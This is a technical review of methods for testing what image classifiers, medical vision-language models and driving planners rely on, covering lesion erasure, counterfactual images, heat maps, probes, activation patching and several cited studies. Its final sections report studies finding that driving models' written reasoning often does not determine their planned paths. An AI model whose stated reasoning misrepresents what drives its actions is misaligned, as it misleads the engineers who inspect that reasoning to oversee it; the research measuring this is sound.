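*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used both methods with controls. The researchers replaced films with others that had the opposite label or, as a control, the same label. They also covered either the region a radiologist had marked or, as a control, an equal region elsewhere. Radiologists read the altered films too. According to the summary by Gurram and colleagues, four systems left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new film had the opposite label. If the labels were right, a system that relied fully on the film should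 have changed nearly all of those answers.

Gurram and colleagues made a more precise edit. They took 219 images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT in which experts had outlined a lesion. A program called LaMa removed the lesion and filled the gap with plausible tissue, a technique called *inpainting*. For comparison, the same program filled a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model *denies* the lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. The main measure is

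P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | edit elsewhere).

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. So does a model that reports no lesion whenever it detects an edit, because it treats both versions alike. A model that depends entirely on the lesion scores 1.

The nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with the lesion intact. With the lesion removed, they still reported it on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images, so by the necessity test the visible lesion was often not needed for a "yes". Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on the main measure, 0.47, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest, 0.27.

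The models made this error less often on unedited images without a lesion, reporting one 9% to 31% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the questions. About half of the questions were about any abnormality, so "yes" was correct if the image showed another problem. But the models also reported 38% to 54% of erased lesions when the question named the finding. The study did not establish which part of the edited images led them to do so.

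### Whether the edit did what it was meant to do

An erasure can leave behind part of the lesion, or signs of it outside the erased area, such as tissue distorted by a brain tumour. To check for this, Gurram and colleagues asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read a mix of edited and unedited images without being told which were which. The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of 36 images from which LaMa had erased it.

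Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct readings of what remained. But the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%) on the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of it. This result doesn't depend on the bad erasures, although it comes from few images and one specialist for each type.

The edits also left traces, and a network trained to find them separated control edits from untouched images with an AUC of 0.83. These traces matter most for models trained on edited images, which may have learned to recognise the editing. Gurram and colleagues trained such a model, MedScope-4B, and tested whether an early version's answers depended on the lesion or the editing. They used 143 images in which that version had found the lesion before any edit.

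| Edit made with LaMa | Lesion denied |
|---|---|
| Distant region filled in | 4.2% |
| Ring around the lesion filled in | 7.7% |
| Lesion erased, then pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

Pasting the lesion back restored the model's answer, so the model was not responding mainly to editing at that spot. The results were less clear with an editing program that was not used in training. With that program, the model missed 20% of intact lesions after a ring edit and 13% after a distant one, so it probably did respond to some traces of editing.

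The most demanding check uses unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, and calculated the same kind of difference. The finished MedScope-4B had scored 0.95 on edited colonoscopy images, but on 103 unedited pairs it scored 0.24, the same as the model it was built from. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.47. MedScope-4B found only 38% of the polyps in the unedited frames. A model can thus do very well on edited images without being better at the task the edits represent. Natural pairs also have weaknesses, because two frames of a video differ in camera angle and lighting too, and few datasets mark findings frame by frame.

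### Generated counterfactual images

Inpainting suits a lesion with a clear outline. It can't show what a film would look like if it came from another scanner, or if the patient were older, because such changes affect the whole image. For these, researchers use a *causal generative model*, which represents an image as the product of named variables and everything else that makes it particular:

image = g(disease, scanner, u).

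Here u stands for whatever the named variables don't explain, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. Producing a counterfactual image means inferring u from the real image, changing one variable, and then generating the image again with the same u.

Suppose a film's brightness is 100, plus 15 if it came from scanner B, plus u. If a film from scanner B has a brightness of 122, u must be 7. Changing the scanner to A and keeping u gives 107. If the generator picked a new u instead of inferring it from the original film, it would produce a film of a different patient, and the comparison would again mix the effect of the scanner with the effects of other differences between the films. For real images, neural networks have to learn g from data.

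The result is only as reliable as the assumed causes. If older people have more heart disease but the model has no arrow from age to the heart, raising a patient's age will change the bones in the image and leave the heart as it was. When researchers regenerate an image without changing any variable, any difference in the classifier's output comes from the generator. A separate network can test whether the intended attribute changed, and doctors who don't know which images are real can judge whether the disease stayed the same. To check a change of scanner, researchers can also scan a few patients on both machines and compare the generated image with the real one, but no such comparison exists for a patient's sex or race.

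In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues applied a causal generative model to a classifier's internal activations instead of its input images, which avoided the need to generate realistic images. The classifier detected Parkinson's disease in brain MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites. Removing site information lowered its AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex information changed it by only 0.004. They conclude that the classifier used the site as a shortcut and did not use sex.

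The conclusion about the site is plausible, since much of the classifier's margin over chance disappeared. But if removing the site also removed some information about the disease, 0.09 overstates the effect of the shortcut. The conclusion about sex is a little too strong, because a classifier could use sex in a way that improves its predictions for some patients and worsens them for others, which would leave the AUC almost unchanged.

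Another way to use generated images is to let the classifier determine what changes. The researcher looks for an image that gets a different answer while staying close to the original:

minimise loss(f(new image), new answer) + distance(new image, original).

The classifier may rely on any feature that differs between the two images. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generative AI to make such pairs for five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking moles, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns within the mole, which dermatologists also use, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The dermatologists didn't need to suspect a cue beforehand,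 but they could describe only changes they could see.

When an edit changes several features at once, the image alone does not show which of them mattered. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, point out that edits chosen to change a classifier's answer often alter colours, shapes or other features by accident. Their method adds a penalty for changing features that it classifies as shortcuts. This gives cleaner images but is a poor choice for an audit, because if a classifier relies on colour balance, holding colour balance fixed will hide the fault. It would be better to let every feature vary and then edit the suspicious ones separately.

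### An agent that proposes its own edits

Most of these tests need a person to suspect a cue or to interpret an image. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the whole process. SAIA proposes a feature that a vision model might rely on, then generates or edits images and records the model's scores. To test its conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature. If the scores don't differ as predicted, it revises the hypothesis and starts again. It usually finishes within two to four rounds.

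To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 vision models, each with a known weakness, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach in the background. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than descriptions from agents that did not check their conclusions. SAIA did less well with dependencies that ran against common associations, which the researchers attribute to its language model having learned those associations.

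Another ten models each relied on two features. SAIA found both features in 80% of cases when a model needed both at once, but in only 20% when either was enough. The researchers suspect that the agent stops looking once it has found one feature. Redundant cues also make necessity tests harder, because removing one leaves the other in place.

SAIA also examined YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, and concluded that it relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is the same fault as in the zebra-crossing example, but the evidence is only suggestive. The agent's generated images with and without crosswalks showed different scenes, and people on a crosswalk may also tend to be nearer the camera or seen from the side. Li and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality of the generated images. A tester could settle the question by painting the stripes out of real street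 photographs, leaving the pedestrians untouched, and making an edit of the same size elsewhere on the road as a control.

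## Tests that look inside the model

A tester who paints the stripes out of street photographs must already suspect that the model relies on the stripes. A developer who has the model's weights can also study its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from the previous layer's numbers as the network turns an image into an output. These might reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Observing activations can suggest that a model relies on a feature, but changing them and measuring the effect on the output gives stronger evidence.

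### Heat maps

The simplest heat maps use gradients. Training already calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A similar calculation for the model's score can continue back to the image, where it gives a value for every pixel:

importance of pixel i = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|.

Here f(x) is the model's score for image x. A bright spot on the map marks pixels where a slight change would alter the score a lot.

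The effect of a slight change can be a poor guide to what the score depends on. Suppose m and s measure, from 0 to 1, how clearly a film shows the hospital's marker and a lung shadow, and the score is the smaller of m + s and 1. On a film that shows both clearly, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if either fades a little. The map is therefore blank at the marker and the shadow, even though the model uses nothing else. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures, instead divides the score among the pixels, so that their shares add up to f(x). Despite the word "relevance" in the method's name, these shares estimate how much the model relies on each pixel.

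Heat maps can also look convincing when they contain no information about what a model has learned. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes sanity checks that Julius Adebayo and other researchers published in 2018. In these checks, some methods produced plausible maps even for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the pattern in its map must come from the image or the method. If a trained network's map looks much the same, it is not evidence of what the network learned.

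Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

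They compared heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged film, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
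| Sound model's map of a tagged film, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of a film without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but almost as much when the model ignored it. A user might therefore reject a sound model. The bottom row represents a user who has no tagged films. With guided backpropagation, the two models' maps of untagged films looked alike, so the user would have no warning. The gradient maps differed more, but a user normally has only one model's maps, and these can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

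Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants saw no explanation, they gave a faulty model a median rating of 4. Those who saw heat maps without a warning about shortcuts gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one 3, which suggests some doubt but not a rejection. Those who were warned before seeing the heat maps gave the same median ratings, so the warning did not help them reject the faulty model.

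*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a method for comparing how well all kinds of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts. It is more hopeful, and argues that some explanations may be effective. For now, heat maps seem most useful for checking a suspected cue on images that contain it.

### Comparing heat maps across a dataset

People can inspect only a limited number of heat maps, so they can miss an unsuspected cue, which may appear in only a fraction of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group all the heat maps for a class by similarity. It found four groups for the horse classifier. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the source tag, which sits in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. The same program found the blue padding that helped another network recognise aeroplanes. Because a group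 of similar maps only suggests that a network uses a particular cue, the researchers then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses explanations of a model to find shortcuts in four medical datasets. It also partly automates the labelling of affected images, which otherwise takes experts a lot of time.

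Grouping doesn't help much if the cue has no shape that a person would recognise, such as whatever reveals a patient's sex on an X-ray. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present a method for such cues called OSCAR, which compares the heat maps of three models. One is the model under test, another has learned the same task from balanced data, and the third has learned to recognise the patient's sex. OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then calculates

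ρ = correlation(e_test, e_sex),

where e is the part of a model's ranking that the balanced model's ranking does not predict. A high ρ means that the tested model differs from the balanced one by giving more weight to regions that reveal sex.

In one experiment, the task was to detect effusion, and all but 50 of the 10,000 training films showed either women with effusion or men without it. The correlation ρ was about 0.9 for one type of network and just under 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions to the pattern, so ρ tracks the strength of the shortcut.

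Two models can still depend on the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues checked more directly by weakening the network's response in regions that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut and strengthening it in those linked to the task. In photographs of faces, where hair colour was the task and gender the shortcut, this raised one network's accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%. A shuffled version of the adjustment left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-served group rose only from 26% to 30% with one network and fell slightly with the other. OSCAR had therefore found regions that mattered in the faces, but the evidence for the X-rays is much weaker. The method also requires aligned images and a record of the attribute in question.

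### Information that a model encodes but may not use

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. It usually has the form

P(attribute) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a probe can predict the patient's sex from new images, the layer *encodes* sex. The network that Banerjee and colleagues retrained to predict race was a test of this kind.

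A network can encode information without using it. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, s for the lung shadow and m for the hospital's marker, and the final score is 4s + 0m. A probe can read the hospital perfectly from m, but changing m has no effect on the score.

Achara and colleagues found something similar in real networks. A probe recognised sex with an AUC of 0.924 in a network that had learned the effusion shortcut and 0.909 in the same type of network trained on balanced data, although the balanced network was much more accurate for its worst-served group. The difference was larger with the other type of network (0.877 against 0.758), so a probe sometimes detects part of the problem. A probe can also miss a cue that the network uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, point out that a cue can keep influencing a decision after researchers have removed nearly everything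 a linear probe could detect, because the network may encode the cue in a more complicated way.

As in the dataset audit, a probe may also predict the hospital indirectly, from signs of the disease. *ICON decomposition* (2026) calls the usual approach misleading because it examines each attribute in isolation. It instead divides the variation in a layer into the shares explained by each attribute and by the outcome, plus an unexplained remainder.

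Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a probe meant to find a particular node in a diagram and report its colour. On some parts of the image, it scored 100% by reporting the colour of whatever node was there.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) studies how shortcuts develop from layer to layer. The researchers attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Each probe predicted the disease, and the researchers defined its confidence as the distance between its prediction and 0.5.

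MedCLIP's average confidence that a lung had collapsed stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 blocks of layers. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 on films with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 on the others. Among films without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher if the patient had a chest drain. In an earlier study with artificial cues, small local marks also affected the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected the earlier ones. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that MedCLIP shows signs of shortcut learning.

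This is weak evidence that the model relies on drains. The largest difference was between patients with and without the disease, which any useful classifier would show. The distance from 0.5 also doesn't show whether a probe favoured the right answer. A program produced the drain labels for films without a collapse, and three of the five films the researchers examined had a drain despite a "no drain" label. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the original chest-drain study.

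Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to look for mirages when a vision-language model has the image. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and genuine if the model expressed uncertainty without it. On radiology questions, simple probes of two open models distinguished the two kinds of answer 75% and 72% of the time, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier given only the text of the answers.

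Accuracy rose to 97% and 96% when the probes received the difference between the activations with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing the answers with and without the image, which makes the high accuracy less impressive. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that confirming it would require changing the activations.

### Concept directions and sparse autoencoders

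A *concept direction* takes a step from encoding towards use. Researchers collect images with and without a concept, such as a hospital tag, and train a linear probe to separate their activations. The probe gives a direction v in which the activations move when the tag is present. The researchers then calculate how the model's score would change along that direction:

slope = ∇f(h) · v.

In the example with the score 4s + 0m, the slope for the hospital's marker is correctly zero. The best-known version of this method, TCAV, reports the fraction of images in a class for which the slope is positive. Like a gradient map, it is limited to measuring the effect of a slight change. It can also test only concepts that someone has already thought of.

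In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those concepts, but it had trouble with the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than heat maps. It was also the only method that led participants to reject the faulty dog classifier, but only among those who had been warned about shortcuts, who gave the classifier a median rating of 2.

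A *sparse autoencoder* can find concepts without a list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many fixed directions d, only a few of which are active for any one input:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b, with most of the z values equal to zero.

Each direction is called a feature, and people name it by looking at the images that activate it most, but these names can be wrong. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "despair", which was most active on a patch of floor in the background. A combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture triggered it. In one late layer, about 14% of the features they checked were most active outside the part of the image that triggered them.

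Switching a feature off shows whether the model uses it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this test to seven types of object with known shortcuts, including freight cars, which often have graffiti on them in the training photographs. The researchers used a single picture of a freight car to trace the features that contributed most to the model's answer, and found one each for graffiti, containers and wheels. They then switched off the graffiti feature and a shortcut feature for each of the other six objects.

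The researchers then measured how well the model's scores separated images with only the shortcut from images with the object. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is good evidence that the model had used those features. A method that analyses all the training images for each object reached 0.917, so using one picture per object worked almost as well. But the researchers knew in advance that these objects had shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show how easily they would have found the shortcuts otherwise.

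### Replacing a cue's activations

Wang and Lu study how a cue's influence spreads through a network. They begin with an image that contains the cue, such as a bird in front of water, and a copy without it. They run the network on both, giving activations h⁺ with the cue and h⁻ without it. Then they run the original image again, but at layer l they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy:

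new activations = (1 − M) × h⁺ + M × h⁻.

M is 1 at the cue's location and 0 everywhere else. The rest of the network then computes a new score, and the share of the cue's effect that has disappeared is

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

Suppose a 12-layer network gives the original picture a "waterbird" score of 8.0 and the copy without water a score of 5.0, so the effect of the water is 3.0. These invented figures show a typical pattern:

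| Layer where the activations are replaced | Score after replacement | Share of the effect removed (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 70% |
| 8 | 7.7 | 10% |
| 11 | 7.9 | 3% |

By layer 8, most of the water's influence has moved to activations at other locations, perhaps including those of the bird. Replacing all the activations at layer 8 would still remove this influence and make the score exactly 5.0, because the remaining layers would receive the same numbers as they do for the copy. Wang and Lu use the term *lock-in* for the point after which replacing only the activations at the cue's location no longer works.

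The tests used a standard convolutional network and a vision transformer on bird pictures and on car pictures with two planted shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset. The median depth was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, but it varied considerably between images. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location before W collapsed.

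To correct a model, Wang and Lu trained an add-on that estimates what the activations would be without the cue, so it needs no cue-free copy in use. Accuracy in the worst-served group was 6 to 9 percentage points higher with the best correction before lock-in than with the best correction after it. When the add-on chose the layer for each image, this accuracy rose from 76% to 94% on the birds and from 48% to 77% on the cars, without any change to the classifier's weights.

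Lock-in is also a reason to be cautious about heat maps taken from late layers, as OSCAR's were by default. A bright area over the bird might partly reflect the water, whose influence has spread there by those layers.

Wang and Lu included only cases in which removing the cue from the image had lowered the score. These edits had therefore already shown that the model relied on the cue, and the replacements showed where in the network its influence could still be removed. The bird and car pictures are composites, so it is easy to make a copy without the cue. This would be harder with an X-ray, because a developer could cover the hospital's marker, but traces of the scanner are spread across the whole film.

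### Deciding what is relevant

Even a perfect replacement experiment measures only how much a model relies on a cue, as do the tests that edit images. Adebayo and colleagues accept that judging whether a cue is spurious takes domain expertise.

Kang and colleagues build that judgment into their test by using boxes that people have drawn around the object in each picture. They delete one of a vision transformer's 196 image patches at a time and record how much the score falls. They then calculate

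average fall for patches outside the box / average fall for patches inside it.

A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. This works for an object with a clear outline, but a box around a patient's chest would also contain any chest drain. A model that detected collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them could then get a misleadingly low ratio.

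## Testing what moves a driving planner

A street scene divides into separate objects more easily than a medical image, where a box around a patient's chest also contains the drain. A tester can delete one car or pedestrian, leave everything else in place, and measure how many metres the planned path moves. Testers can also determine which road users are relevant without relying on the training data. People can watch a recording and judge which ones mattered to the driver, and positions and speeds show which ones could have collided with the car. Some newer planners also output a written reason for each path, which testers can compare with what the planner does.

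### Deleting road users

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Causal Agents*, using motion-forecasting models, which predict a car's path from a map and the tracked positions of other road users instead of from camera images. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user that influenced the recorded car. Although they were told to include doubtful cases, and the researchers counted a road user as causal if even one person marked it, only 13% of road users qualified.

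The researchers then deleted all the others, which should leave the correct path unchanged. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For a model called MultiPath++, this error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the average hides larger changes that cancel out, because the error fell in 43% of scenes. The researchers therefore also averaged

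|error after deletion − error before deletion|

over all scenes. For MultiPath++ this was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error, and for the six models they compared it ranged from 25% to 38%. Most scenes hardly changed, while a few changed by more than a metre and some by as much as 8 metres.

The number of deletions mattered a great deal. When the researchers deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change across models was 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the causal ones. The models were thus almost three times as sensitive to the causal road users.

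The remaining sensitivity could come from shortcuts, such as using the number of parked cars in a distant car park. It could also come from the deletions themselves, because removing most of the traffic creates unusually empty scenes, which may have been rare in training. Some predictions did not follow the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the models had been using other cars to work out where the road went. The labels were also imperfect, because labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue. A model that anticipated braking at the front of the queue would therefore have appeared to rely on something irrelevant.

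### Scoring objects by physics

Five people can't label every scene a planner encounters, so *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses physics instead of human judgment. The method works on planners that represent each detected road user as a separate list of numbers. It sets one list to zero, reruns the planning part of the network, and records how much the path changes. The object's *influence* is this change divided by the largest change for any object in the frame, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

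The object's *plausibility* estimates whether it could physically affect the car:

plausibility = detector's confidence × max(path overlap, urgency) × class weight.

Path overlap measures how far the object, or its predicted position a moment later, lies within the strip of road the car will use. Urgency rises towards 1 as the time to a collision shrinks, and the class weight can count pedestrians and cyclists more heavily. The score is then

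score = influence × (1 − plausibility).

The full formula has another factor for objects whose influence varies between conditions such as rain and sun, but measuring that variation takes more than one frame. The method flags a score above 0.5 as reliance on a shortcut. It sets the score to 0 for any object with a plausibility of at least 0.6, so that object is never flagged.

These invented values show how this works in one frame:

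| Object | Path changes by | Influence | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking ahead in the lane | 2.0 m | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 (protected) |
| Van parked in a side lot | 1.6 m | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 1.2 m | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Bicycle against a distant wall | 0.1 m | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The pedestrian has a confidence of 0.8, an overlap of 0.3, an urgency of 0.5 and a class weight of 1, which give a plausibility of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The method flags only the van. Flagging by influence alone, with the same threshold, would also flag the braking car and the pedestrian.

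### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues first tested the method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with built-in shortcuts such as braking for roadside mailboxes. About 95% of the objects the method flagged were shortcuts, compared with 34% when objects were flagged by influence alone, and the method found 89% of all the shortcuts. But most of the shortcut objects were well away from the car's path, where a physical standard works best.

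They then audited SparseDrive, a public camera-based planner, on 81 frames of real driving with 4,016 detected road users. Deleting a road user that could very plausibly matter to the planner's decision changed the planned path by 0.046 on a relative scale, about nine times the 0.005 change from deleting an implausible one.

On average, however, the most influential implausible road user in a frame changed the path by 0.048. Guo and colleagues conclude that in some frames the planner relies on an irrelevant road user as heavily as on a relevant one. The comparison probably exaggerates the fault, because it compares the largest of many values with an average. Each frame had about 50 road users, and the largest of several dozen small, noisy effects can easily exceed the average of a few real ones.

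Masking the flagged road users before replanning had little effect. An index of how stable the path is when irrelevant road users disappear rose from 0.887 to 0.896, and the average path error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The influence of the relevant road users fell from 0.047 to 0.033. Guo and colleagues take the small change in path error as evidence that this open-loop score can't detect reliance on shortcuts. That may be true, but the stability index also barely changed.

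### What physics leaves out

Some objects matter because of traffic rules. A school bus stopped in the oncoming lane with its stop arm out has a plausibility close to 0 because it is stationary and off the car's path. If a planner stopped for the bus, as the law often requires, the method could flag the bus as a shortcut, and masking it would make the car drive on. A parked van that might hide a child would also score as irrelevant, although a careful driver slows down for it.

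Protecting every plausible object causes the opposite error. Suppose a planner has learned to follow the car in front through junctions regardless of the traffic light. The car is relevant, so the method would never flag this reliance, even when it leads the planner through a red light. Raising the protection limit wouldn't help. Influence can't exceed 1, so in a single frame no object with a plausibility of 0.5 or more can score above 0.5, with or without the protection.

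The score also can't reveal evidence that the planner fails to use. A pedestrian in the road who has no effect on the planned path has an influence of 0 and therefore a score of 0. Because the method divides by the largest change in each frame, some object always has an influence of 1, even if deleting it moves the path by only a centimetre. The plausibility values come from the planner's detector, so they are wrong whenever its estimate of an object's position or speed is wrong.

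### Why stated reasons can mislead

The written reasoning of a driving VLA seems to be an easier way to learn what its decisions depend on. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, for example, might generate a sentence about slowing for a red light and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Its reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what caused the model to produce that path.

A planner's path doesn't have to depend on the text it writes. In Alpamayo-1.5, the part that generates the path receives information from both the text and the cameras, so it could ignore the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other designs that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. The scene is then a confounder, which can make the text and the path agree even if the text doesn't affect the path.

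CausalDriveBench suggests that good answers about a scene are not evidence of faithful reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models 7,285 questions about which objects were active, dormant or distractors, and about what would happen if something in the scene changed. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% right. Random guessing would get 45.8%, and four driving models scored lower, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. The researchers counted any answer their software couldn't read as wrong, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstands causes. ORION, another driving VLA, scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, apparently because the software couldn't read its answers.

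Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths. The correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but got only 54.9% of the questions right. But with just 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's path depends on its reasoning.

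Chembu and colleagues also described a change to the scene in text and asked the models for a new path. ORION gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7%. But the camera images still showed the original scene, so a model that gave the images more weight than the text would also have failed this test.

### Editing the reasoning

A direct test of faithfulness changes the model's written reasoning and leaves the images alone. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this with four driving VLAs. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model generate a path from the edited version. In one kind of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example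 changing a nudge to the left around a truck into a nudge to the right. Other edits deleted the text, replaced it with dots, or inserted a decision from another scene.

Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. As a control, the researchers also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and calculated

effect of an edit = path change with the edit − path change with the paraphrase.

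If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.7 metres. To compare models, this effect was divided by the path change caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 14% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (earlier version) | 7% | 1% | 15% | 2% |
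| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 1% |

Changing the meaning of the reasoning text moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, so the content of their reasoning had little effect on their paths. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a change in meaning than to losing the text, and its path moved by an average of 0.64 metres when the decision was rewritten.

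It isn't clear how large this effect should be. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, so a fifth of that effect is substantial. A safe planner also shouldn't follow a false sentence when the cameras clearly show something else. But a fifth is too little for an engineer to treat the reasoning as the full explanation of a path.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 uses its reasoning. On an empty simulated road, the researchers repeatedly replaced the model's text with reasoning about a stopped car. After 5.9 seconds, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less than in matched runs without the replacement. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres, while reinserting the model's own text in the same way had no clear effect. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits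 because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5, which may have made it depend more on the text.

Text affected ORION very differently. One passage that had preceded braking shortened its planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a single word from the passage, repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's did in the same study, so that comparison alone would have wrongly identified ORION as the more faithful model.

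In a smaller test, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 five invented reasons, including emergency braking and turns in both directions, and the path stayed the same. But they used only one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light, so the two larger studies are better evidence. How much the words matter probably depends on the scene. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues also report that it depends on how visible an obstacle is.

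### When the words and the path disagree

In scenes where a model's unedited reasoning specified a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from the dataset used for Alpamayo-1.5. As with ORION, this agreement doesn't show that AutoVLA's reasoning determines its path, since editing the reasoning had a small effect.

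The test may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because the model's reasoning often describes small movements within a lane. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. All four AI judges they tried detected mismatches better when they also received the car's position relative to its lane.

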